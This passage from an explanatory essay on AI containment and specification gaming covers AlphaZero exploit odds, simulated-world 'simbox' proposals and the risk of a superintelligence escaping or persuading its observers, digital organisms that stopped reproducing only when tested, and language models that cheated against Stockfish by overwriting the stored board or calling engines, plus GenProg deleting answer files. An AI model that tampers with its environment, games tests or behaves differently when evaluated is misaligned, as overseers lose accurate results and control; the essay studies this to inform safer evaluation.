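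(1/362)^20 = 362^−20 ≈ 7 × 10^−52

AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in training. If each game lasted 200 moves and the sequence could start at any of them, there would be about 4.2 billion chances to find it, and the expected number of successes would be about 3 × 10^−42. In a real game, occupied points make many moves illegal, but even with 250 choices per move, the probability of success on each attempt is only about 10^−48.

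Partial rewards make a long sequence of correct moves much easier to find. If the score rises after every few correct moves and training reliably keeps each improvement, the player has to guess only the next few moves at a time.

| Correct moves needed for each reward | Average number of guesses to find all 20 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,240 |
| 2 | 1.3 million |
| 4 | 86 billion |
| 10 | 8 × 10^25 |
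| 20 | 1.5 × 10^51 |

With 4.2 billion chances, random play would easily find the exploit if the score rose after every two correct moves, but would probably miss it if the score rose only after every four. Real training is less reliable than this calculation assumes, because it can miss a small reward or lose an improvement it has already made.

An exploit that needs one particular move takes only 362 random guesses on average. The tic-tac-toe crash was probably even easier to find, because any sufficiently distant square would do. Longer exploits can be easy to find for the same reason. If an engine overwrites its memory when a game goes past 1,000 positions, any game longer than that will trigger the fault. The difficulty of finding an exploit by chance depends on the share of all sequences that work, which a developer who doesn't know about the fault can't calculate.

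Trained agents don't play at random either. If each of the 20 moves were a natural Go move that the agent played half the time, the probability of the full sequence would be about one in a million. It would turn up in roughly 20 of AlphaZero's 21 million games, even if it could start at only one point in each game. If each were instead a terrible move that the agent played once in 10,000 times, the probability would be 10^−80. Training therefore explores very little strange play, even though it explores good play thoroughly.

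Even after a lucky success, AlphaZero might not learn the trick. Its move probabilities are trained to match the results of its search, so a surprising win doesn't directly make the winning moves more likely. The win has to raise the network's estimates of the positions that led to it, and those estimates then have to change which moves the search selects. One game in 21 million would hardly change the estimates.

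An agent could still take over the engine if it worked out the sequence of inputs by reasoning, as people did with *Super Mario World*.

### When the agent knows more than its designers

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* proposes a working rule for any superintelligence with more complicated options than a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle", a system that only answers questions about what follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The rule is to assume at least a 1/3 chance that such a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, meaning it may use strategies people can't foresee.

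The entry supports this with a list of ways to win a real-world game of chess, from bribing the opponent with candy to sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent looks like a cheat. Arbital chose the figure of 1/3, without calculating it, to give a definite meaning to the vague claim that almost all real-world problems are, or might be, this open-ended.

An agent might also use facts that people haven't discovered. If you asked someone in the tenth century how people would cool their houses a thousand years later, they might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the house. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and even if you showed them the blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how a gas's pressure is related to its temperature.

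The air conditioner works as an example because its inventors knew more physics than people in the tenth century. AlphaZero's developers, by contrast, know about candy, cameras and radio, while its inputs contain only the board. Arbital's rule depends on the agent already knowing a great deal about the world or being able to find it out. That is a fair assumption about a superintelligence that has read widely, but not about a program trained only on Go positions, however well it plays.

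Arbital acknowledges that a physical connection isn't enough. A pebble thrown on Earth has a tiny gravitational effect on the Moon, but according to the entry, an AI probably couldn't use this because it couldn't isolate an effect it could control. The rule is also hard to apply to a superintelligence that can only choose among 362 Go moves. It could certainly exploit the psychology of human opponents, but in self-play on a correct engine, its options may be no more complicated than the oracle's.

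Still, Arbital gives a good reason not to base a safety plan on an agent's ignorance alone. It warns that designers who rely on having found an exception to the rule violate its "Omni Test", which a system passes only if it would still be safe after becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. A plan that relies on AlphaZero not knowing about people fails this test, because an all-knowing AlphaZero would know about them.

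### Raising an agent in a simulated world

AlphaZero is ignorant of everything outside Go because the world of the game is so small. Could developers build a much richer world and still keep a more capable agent ignorant of what is outside it?

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed something like this under the name "leakproof singularity". According to the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he recommended in a talk that developers create AI in simulated worlds, go slowly, and allow no external input and no "red pills", which in the film *The Matrix* let people leave the simulation. People would watch the simulation, but its inhabitants must not be able to tell how the observers reacted, or the inhabitants could learn to manipulate them.

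Chalmers didn't think this could work perfectly. A simulation that nobody observes is useless, and as soon as somebody observes it, information gets out and affects them. A superintelligence that understood its observers could persuade them to release it. Developers would therefore have to stop information about people from getting in, but people design the simulated world, and its design reveals something about them. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but that simulated worlds would still be a safer place to study earlier, less capable systems.

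Simple agents already exploit quirks in the design of their worlds. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two. Some of the best evolved networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They learned to reverse their last result, eating one object and refusing the next. The researchers' program set the order, but the networks could exploit it without any information about the researchers.

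When training AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues ended any chess game that went on too long and counted it as a draw. One of the network's inputs is the number of moves so far. A losing player could therefore benefit from dragging the game out until the limit, though they don't report that AlphaZero did this. AlphaZero could use the limit without wondering who had set it and why, as a person might.

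### Worlds without computers

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) gives a more detailed plan. A simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", is a simulated world for testing whether a design for an AI agent is both capable and altruistic. The agents would normally spend their whole lives inside it. Developers would decide how much information to take out by weighing its value against the risk, and for some agents they would take out only a score.

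Cannell's main safeguard is to keep the agents' knowledge primitive. They would live in low-technology worlds without even the concepts of computation and simulation. Magic could replace technology, so that developers could still see how well the agents invented things. Cannell argues that what an agent can do depends heavily on what it has learned. A genius like von Neumann, raised in a village in 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato, but more likely a farmer. Cannell therefore considers the risk of escape extremely small, but would not put an agent that had read much of the internet into a simbox, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

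The comparison with von Neumann is persuasive about what an agent can reach and discover. A villager who knows nothing about electronics would struggle to attack a computer, even if the whole village is running on one. Keeping that knowledge out of a simbox would be difficult, though. The simplest simbox Cannell suggests is a text game in which a large language model describes the world, and the model would have learned about computers and simulations from its training data. Cannell also suggests that human players might guide young agents, and those players could also introduce modern ideas.

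Critics in related discussions also objected to the resources required. Today's most capable models learn from huge amounts of human writing. If developers can't use that writing, the agents may have to build up equivalent knowledge over many simulated years. Cannell's plan requires blocking only ideas that would be out of place in the simulated world, not all human knowledge, but someone would still have to filter everything the agents learned.

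Agents might also guess that someone made their world. One critic thought an advanced AI could easily come up with the idea that its world was a computation inside another computation, and might then behave well just in case. Cannell considers a version of this a bigger problem than escape. If agents believe their life is a test, followed by reward or punishment, they have a reason to act altruistically whether or not they are altruistic. Human societies without computers have repeatedly developed such beliefs. Cannell therefore wants to design worlds whose inhabitants don't expect anyone to judge them for altruism, and takes some encouragement from ancient Greek philosophy and Confucianism.

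A much simpler world would be easier to secure. Another proposal is to place a neural network inside the Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. A programmer could plausibly implement those rules without bugs. The agent might still work out that somebody had built its world, but it could do little except try to persuade the experimenters or sabotage the experiment. A critic pointed out that it may be infeasible to simulate an AI this way in enough detail for the experiment to be useful.

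### Organisms that played dead

Agents can also spoil a test without believing anything about it. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, under frequent mutation. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage so that he could study how organisms became robust to harmful mutations.

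As Lehman and colleagues describe, he set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped copying rates from rising, but after staying constant at first, they began to increase.

Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. They therefore appeared not to reproduce in the test, even though they reproduced faster than their ancestors in the main environment.

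Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that the organisms could no longer distinguish the two environments. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half of the time, for example, had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it could then benefit from the task in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

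These organisms had no concept of an experimenter, a simulation or a test. To evade the test, they at first needed only a difference between the two environments and a benefit from responding to it. After the first fix, they evaded it without relying on that difference. An agent that lacks the word "simulation" could evade a simbox's tests in the same way, particularly if developers kept choosing the designs that scored best for altruism.

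The contributor who asked about AlphaGo's threats also conjectured that training would not produce an agent that behaves well until people start using it and then tries to affect the real world, because nothing in training would reward doing so. Ofria's organisms did evolve to behave one way when tested and another way afterwards. But copying in the main environment determined which organisms left descendants, so evolution selected for success outside the test. When AlphaZero trains only on self-play, nothing it might achieve outside Go affects its training. Developers who retrain an agent on what happens after its release remove that protection.

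## What an agent can reach and what it knows, compared across chess and program repair

AlphaZero can only choose moves, and it knows only about the board. Either limit might be enough to keep it from exploiting anything outside the game, so its record can't show which one matters. People who call such a system closed usually mean that it has both limits. Other systems have only one, which makes it possible to examine an agent's action interface and its knowledge separately.

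| | Little or no knowledge beyond the task | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow interface** | AlphaZero playing chess | Language models choosing among three chess commands |
| **Broad interface** | GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty programs | Language models playing chess through a command line |

An interface is narrow if the agent's inputs can cause only a few kinds of effect, even if there are many possible inputs. A language model can send a chess program any text, so it has far more inputs than AlphaZero. But if the program ignores everything except valid commands, nearly all of those inputs have no effect. A command line is broad because its user can read files, change them or start other programs.

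The systems in the table differ in their training and goals, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. The comparison in the right-hand column comes closest to one, because researchers have tested some of the same language models with both kinds of interface.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

In chess, as in Go, AlphaZero could take control of the host computer only through a bug in the game program, and it could find such a bug only by accident.

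Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy* describes how DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero's performance without being given the rules. MuZero learned how the game behaves by interacting with it, and plans using what it learned. That could make some bugs easier to exploit. If a sequence of moves regularly triggered a helpful bug, MuZero could learn to predict the bug and plan towards it. AlphaZero's search can't do this because it uses the exact rules. MuZero would still have to come across the bug first, and its moves are no more powerful than AlphaZero's.

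### Broad knowledge and three chess commands

A large language model learns from text about chess, programming, operating systems and people. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 50 of these models very few ways to act on that knowledge. On each turn, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves.

An intermediary program searched each reply for one of the three commands. A model lost the game if it gave three invalid replies at one step, or if it used ten exchanges without moving. The game ended in a draw after 100 moves by each side.

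Most models couldn't consistently beat a chess opponent that picked legal moves at random. Of the 44 models that scored any points, 15 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These won 45% of their games on average, while the other 29 won 0.7%. Failures to follow the instructions ended 24% of the reasoning models' games and 72% of the others'. Another 35 models lost every game because they failed to follow the instructions.

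About 62% of the models' mistakes were replies without a recognisable command. The rest were illegal moves, which some models submitted even after the program had listed the legal ones. Some games ended because a model kept requesting the board and the legal moves until it had used up its exchanges.

Many of the weaker models that followed the instructions moved their pieces around until the game reached its limit and ended in a draw, which was worth half a point. Qwen2.5-Max did this in 97% of its games. If somebody had trained an agent on this score, that behaviour might have been an exploit. Here it was probably weak play, because the instructions didn't mention the limit and the results didn't affect the models' training.

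Kolasani and colleagues attribute every interrupted game to invalid replies, too many exchanges, or technical errors such as timeouts. They have no separate category for attempts to attack the program. If a model had typed a command to delete a file, this would have looked like any other invalid reply and only used up one of its attempts. *LLM Chess* therefore shows how little a knowledgeable model can do through a narrow interface, but not whether any model tried to do more. The limit also depends on the intermediary program handling every possible text correctly, which is harder than handling the numbers from 0 to 361.

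Newer models are much less clumsy. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests 12 models at Chinese chess, which they play using a small set of commands, including one that lets them try out a line of moves before playing it. Four of the strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, recovered from at least 88% of their rejected commands, while two weak models recovered from under 5%. So developers can't rely on clumsiness to contain a language model.

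*Game Arena* (2026) uses an even simpler setup for chess. The model is given the position, the moves so far and its colour, and replies with a move. The prompt tells it to play its strongest move, because otherwise it might reasonably play a friendly or entertaining game. AlphaZero didn't need this instruction because its training determined what counted as success. A language model infers what counts as success partly from the prompt, so changing a few words can change which exploits seem worthwhile.

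### The same models with a command line

In another chess experiment from 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a command line. According to Fortune (2025), they told the models to play Black and try to beat Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess engines. The models entered their moves through the command line but could also use it to run other commands.

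Many of the models used Stockfish itself to choose their moves or overwrote the game's files. Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* explains that models sometimes replaced the stored position with one in which they were winning. They had worked out that Stockfish would resign if it evaluated its position as 500 centipawns, or five pawns, behind.

Fortune reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to cheat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that o3, a later OpenAI model, cheated in 88% of runs.

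*Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that when the prompt described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time.

Kolasani and colleagues also tested all five of these models. In the table, a win in *LLM Chess* counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Each range covers different versions or settings of the same model.

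| Model | Average score against a random player in *LLM Chess* | Behaviour with a command line against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96–100% | Cheated in 88% of runs |
| o1-preview | 68% | Quick to cheat |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32% | Quick to cheat |
| GPT-4o | 40–48% | Almost never cheated until the prompt changed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47–48% | Almost never cheated until the prompt changed |

More than half of R1's games in *LLM Chess* ended because it failed to give a valid command. Yet it readily tampered with the game when it had a command line. So a model that struggles with a narrow interface may still do a lot of damage with a broad one.

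The two experiments differed in their opponents and prompts as well as their interfaces, so it is hard to say exactly how much the interface contributed. But none of the three commands in *LLM Chess* could change a file, so unless the intermediary program had a bug, a model couldn't have edited the stored position, regardless of its knowledge or goals.

### Objections to the chess experiment

One critic objected that Palisade's prompt didn't forbid what the models did. Palisade asked the models to win against a powerful chess engine, told them how to submit moves, and invited them to "take a look around", but didn't tell them that they could only submit moves.

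Winning honestly was also practically impossible. Kolasani and colleagues estimated the strength of o3, on its low-effort setting, at 758 on the Elo scale. The average player on Chess.com has a rating of 611, and Magnus Carlsen has 2,839. The standard formula for Elo ratings is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

According to this formula, a player rated 758 would score about one point in every 160,000 games against Carlsen, and Stockfish is stronger than Carlsen. A model might therefore have treated the task as a puzzle about the computer rather than about chess.

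These are good objections to calling the models dishonest. They matter much less for containment, because a model that misunderstands its instructions can overwrite a file just as easily as a dishonest one.

Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar test with tic-tac-toe. Under prompts that encouraged creative or evil behaviour, OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board so that it already had two marks in a row. It also proposed changing the code so that a full board counted as a win. These proposals relied on the information that a program was storing the board, which the evolved network that crashed its tic-tac-toe opponents did not have.

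### Newer models in 2026

In September 2026, Dean Valentine reported that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still cheated on simple variants of the 2025 tests. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated his chess test in *CheatBench* and criticised it for not making clear whether the models could use an engine. His prompt asked the models to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues instead asked the models to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, the cheating rate fell sharply.

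*CheatBench*'s own board-game test is designed to avoid these problems. The model plays chess or Go against another AI model and starts from a favourable position, so it has a realistic chance of winning honestly. A configuration file contains the address of a game engine, and it counts as cheating if the model calls that engine, but not if it only reads the file.

Grok 4.7 still tried to cheat in all of its board games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 2% for Claude Fable 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model cheated in every attempt at several of *CheatBench*'s other tasks, so its board game results don't show that it is generally honest. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

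A model's cheating rate also depended on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. When a general-purpose harness replaced the developer's own, the rate in board games rose from 50% to 94% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and fell from 31% to 14% for Kimi K3.

### A broad interface without knowledge

GenProg has a broad interface but almost no knowledge. Lehman and colleagues describe how it repairs faulty software by evolution, giving each altered version of a program a point for every test it passes. GenProg has no concept of a file or an operating system, but each altered version is itself a program and can do anything the operating system allows.

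One of GenProg's exploits didn't need this freedom. When researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order, so an empty list passed.

In other experiments, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores even though they were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring program gave full marks when the files were missing. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the change that caused the deletion, but a single misplaced instruction could have been enough.

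Besides producing a bad output, the candidate changed files that it was not supposed to be able to affect. Its competitors also received perfect scores, so deleting the files gave it little advantage over candidates that benefited from the deletion. The interface was so broad that one accident spoiled the experiment before selection could refine the behaviour.

Researchers also limited each candidate program's processor time to keep it from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no calculations. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

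In each case, researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, but they had to discover each exploit before they could block it.

### What knowledge adds

A program can delete a file or sleep with a single instruction, and evolution can easily find that instruction by chance. Knowledge matters more for exploits that take several steps.

Suppose that an exploit requires five commands in the right order, with 1,000 plausible commands to choose from at each step and no reward until the end. Random guessing would take an average of 1,000^5, or 10^15, attempts. Now suppose that a model has read about operating systems and picks the right command 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the exploit is

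0.8^5 ≈ 33%

If an error message lets the agent retry each step once, with the same chance of success, it gets past each step 96% of the time. Its chance of completing all five steps rises to 0.96^5, or about 82%. These numbers are made up, but they show how knowledge and feedback can turn a practically impossible search into a few attempts.

Replacing the chess position was an exploit of this kind. A model had to find where the game stored the position, interpret the notation, write a position that favoured Black, and predict that Stockfish would resign. GenProg would be very unlikely to find such an exploit through random changes. Language models were trained on text about chess notation, file systems and engines, so they could plan the exploit without first finding it by chance.

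More capable models also seem to notice more opportunities. On four matched tasks outside board games, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer planted clues than three newer models. The two older models also cheated less often after finding a clue, which depends on willingness as well as skill.

### Willingness to use an exploit

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures this willingness in eight settings. In one, a model can reach its sales quota by recording an invalid sale. In others, it can invent a summary of a missing article, send a feedback link mainly to friendly customers, or hide an email that recommends a rival assistant. Two programming settings include a test that expects a wrong answer, and two sets of multiple-choice questions offer a high score for a wrong or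 harmful choice.

Some of the measures allow for innocent mistakes. For the feedback link, the score is

max(0, share of angry customers who get no link − share of friendly customers who get no link)

A model that forgot the link 30% of the time with both groups would therefore score zero.

All the leading models in the study exploited most settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average exploit rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are now old, so the comparisons between types of training are more useful than the rankings.

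Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a 32% rise could be from 25% to 33%. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, probably because the first had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The next smallest, 56%, was from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

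The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because developers use many coding tasks in reasoning training, where exploiting a faulty test can earn a reward. But the training also made the models more capable. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them, so part of the increase may reflect skill rather than willingness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general change in how the models reason.

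Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited the settings more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort. Every model also had at least one setting in which longer reasoning reduced its exploit rate.

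The study also tested two ways of discouraging exploits. One gave models an honest option when a task was impossible, such as skipping the missing article. In the data-entry setting, this cut the exploit rate to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model, but it worked less well for programming. The other explicitly forbade the particular exploit, which almost eliminated false sales but reduced exploits in programming only modestly. Forbidding exploits would probably help less in ordinary use, where developers don't know every possible exploit in advance.

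None of this shows whether a model could escape from a closed interface. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that required little skill so they could compare weak and strong models. A model that records an invalid sale uses the sales tool in a way the interface allows. The same model would have only three commands in *LLM Chess*, however willing it was to cheat.

Developers can also make exploits harder to carry out. *Every Model Cheats* describes another benchmark, in which 13 models used tools in a restricted environment without internet access. Making that environment more secure reduced exploits by 87.7%. Like a specific prohibition, this kind of change works best against exploits that developers have already thought of. Removing the command line would also block many they haven't thought of, but the model could no longer do much of the work people want AI agents to do.

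## When what was learned in a simulator is used outside it

Developers usually train an agent in a simulator to use the result elsewhere. They might install the trained policy in a machine, build a design the search produced, or study the agent's moves. These are all declared outputs, so they can leave even a perfectly closed simulator, along with any exploit they contain.

### An aircraft brake with a near-perfect score

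In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft as they land. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for runways, though Lehman and colleagues set the story on an aircraft carrier.

The programs had to handle planes of 4 to 25 tonnes landing at 30 to 100 metres per second. They had to stop each plane within 335 metres, without a force of more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or a deceleration of more than 2.8 g for the pilot. A plane landing at 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of at least

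*v*² / 2*d* = 100² / (2 × 335) ≈ 15 m/s²

This is about 1.5 g, so a program had to brake the fastest planes hard, but less than twice as hard as the minimum.

Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs that seemed to stop even heavy bombers nearly perfectly. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook caught the cable. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. The evolved programs created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The score rewarded low stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot, so a recorded force of zero earned a perfect score.

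Lehman and colleagues don't explain how a plane could stop with no force acting on it. Feldt's published scoring also penalised planes that ran past the end of the tape, so the false zero may have affected the stress measurements but not the simulated motion.

The program did no harm in the simulator, but on a real runway it could have snapped the cable, torn off the hook or injured the pilot.

In his published work, Feldt evolved 80 programs, using 25 simulated landings to score each candidate, and then tested the finished programs on 10,000 landings. On average, they met all the requirements in 87% of the tests, and the best program failed 4% of them. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

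Feldt evolved many programs because he hoped to combine them. If three programs vote and only one makes a mistake, the other two can outvote it. Of the 120 possible trios from his ten best programs, 41 failed less often than their best member did alone. But voting offers little protection against an error in the simulator, because all the programs evolved in that simulator and could learn to exploit the same error. Feldt called the environment that scores the programs a "single point of failure" and warned that it must be free from errors.

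A simulator can also mislead when its code has no errors. Feldt's simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulic system and the oscillations caused by the tape stretching. It also calculated the plane's motion only every 62.5 milliseconds, during which a plane moving at 100 metres per second travels more than 6 metres. A program could therefore pass every simulated test and still fail on a runway because the real brakes responded more slowly. By 2002 Feldt thought nobody should use evolved programs directly in dependable systems without severely restricting which parts of the system they could affect.

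### Why optimisation finds the simulator's errors

For any policy π, its score in the simulator can be written as

*S*(π) = *R*(π) + *e*(π)

where *R* is how well the policy would do in reality and *e* is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for a high *S*, and it can get one by increasing either *R* or *e*. Nothing in the score distinguishes the two.

Suppose one braking program in 10,000 triggers a fault that gives it a perfect score. An engineer who tried 100 random programs would have a 99% chance of missing the fault. Each of Feldt's published runs had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations, for a total of 200,000 programs. Even if all of these were random, about 20 would trigger the fault, and selection would copy them more often than programs that didn't trigger it.

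Small errors matter too. Suppose that *R* and *e* are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_e. If a candidate scores *s* points above average in the simulator, the part of its advantage that comes from error is, on average,

*s* × σ_e² / (σ_R² + σ_e²)

The errors account for 10% of the apparent advantage if they vary a third as much as real performance, and for half if they vary equally. Late in training, when the surviving candidates are about equally good in reality, most of the apparent differences between them may be error.

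A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its results will transfer, because the simulator can be accurate for 99.99% of policies and badly wrong about the one that training selects.

### Designs that failed inspection

William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new molecule similar to the hollow, cage-shaped buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. Lehman and colleagues recount that the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, an arrangement for which the model gave a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to forbid this. The next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

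Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs earlier work had identified as probably optimal. The system met the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

These designs did little harm because an expert could see what was wrong with them. Control programs are harder to inspect. Feldt's evolved programs were difficult to read even though they averaged only about 100 elements, and a neural network can have millions of weights. Developers therefore have to judge control programs mainly by their behaviour. If they test a program only in the simulator it was trained in, an exploit will look like skill. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good too soon, and he might have missed a fault that raised them by only a few percent.

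### A fusion reactor controlled by a policy from a simulator

Policies trained in simulators can also work well in reality. Dharna and colleagues list plasma control in fusion reactors among the real-world successes of reinforcement learning. For that project, Degrave and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep a very hot plasma away from the walls. The network adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It trained only in a simulator and then controlled the real machine in Lausanne without further training.

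To make this possible, the team used a simulator based on the known physics of plasmas and magnets. Some properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, were uncertain, so they varied these during training within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also simulated delays, noisy measurements and the behaviour of the power supplies. They used the reward, and rules for ending a training episode early, to keep the policy away from conditions that were dangerous or that the simulator modelled badly.

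Varying the simulator changes what training rewards. If *k* stands for one choice of the uncertain properties, the policy now has to achieve a high

average over *k* of *S*(π, *k*)

A trick that works only for one exact value of the plasma's resistance raises this average very little. Thompson's plan to test each circuit on about ten chips relied on the same idea. Neither method helps with an error that is the same in every version, such as a physical effect the simulator always leaves out. Keeping the policy away from badly modelled conditions can help with those errors, but only if the developers know roughly which conditions those are.

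The Swiss team had well-understood equations and data from many earlier experiments on the same machine, so they knew a lot about where their simulator was unreliable. The network produced several plasma shapes on the real tokamak and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. This is strong evidence that an imperfect simulator can be good enough, although developers who know less about their machine shouldn't expect the same result.

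### Learning Doom inside a neural network

People wrote the equations for the simulators of aircraft brakes and plasmas. Another option is to train a neural network to predict what an environment will do next and use the network in place of the environment. Researchers call such a network a learned simulator or *world model*.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent had solved the task if it survived more than 750 steps on average over 100 attempts.

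They first recorded 10,000 episodes in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, in a simulation made entirely of these predictions.

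In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some episodes. In other episodes, it moved in a way that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. A player of the real game can't do either.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this was easy. The predicting network had learned from random play, so a trained controller could reach situations unlike any in the network's training data, where the predictions were unreliable. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as input, which they compare to letting a player see all of the game engine's memory instead of just the screen.

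Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The network predicted a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and a setting called the *temperature*, τ, controlled how often the less likely ones occurred. In the usual formula, for an event with probability *p*, the adjusted probability is

*p*^(1/τ) / (*p*^(1/τ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/τ))

Suppose a monster has a 10% chance of shooting. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 10%. At 1.15 it rises to about 13%, and at 0.1 it falls to about 3 in 10 billion. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures, then tested them in the real game.

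| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller was nearly perfect in the learned game but slightly worse in the real one than a player moving at random, which scored 210. It didn't need a clever exploit in the learned game, because the monsters there never shot at it whatever it did. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, so the controller did better in the real game than in training. Its score in the real game also beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard, although its results varied widely between attempts.

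Scores in the learned game were highest at the temperature that worked worst in the real game, so nobody could have used them to choose 1.15. The researchers had to test in the real game to find out which temperature worked. That was easy with Doom, but testing on a real aircraft brake would be expensive or dangerous.

A model can also estimate how uncertain its predictions are, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Or developers can use the learned simulator only for early training and then continue in the real environment, if they can tolerate the mistakes the agent will make there.

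### What a bug means in a learned simulator

Programmers can check a Go engine against the rules of Go, but the learned version of Doom has no written specification to check it against. About 1.7 million weights in the predicting network together determine how the game behaves, and there is no separate rule for things like fireballs.

The fireball would vanish even if the program that runs the network multiplied every number correctly and never entered a weird state. Its vanishing is wrong only by comparison with the game that the network is supposed to imitate. "Bug" therefore has to mean prediction error, a difference between what the network predicts and what the real environment would do.

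An agent can exploit only the simulator's bugs, but in a learned simulator nearly every prediction is at least slightly wrong. There is also no faulty line for a programmer to find and correct, as there is in a hand-written simulator. The Doom network couldn't even keep track of how many monsters there were. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned model's blind spots as new laws of physics for the agent. The usual repair is to let the agent act in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the network, but the agent may then find errors somewhere else.

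A learned simulator is still closed. The Doom controller's actions changed only numbers inside the program, so the controller could satisfy noninterference as well as a Go engine can. The danger comes from using the controller outside the simulator.

### Newer world models

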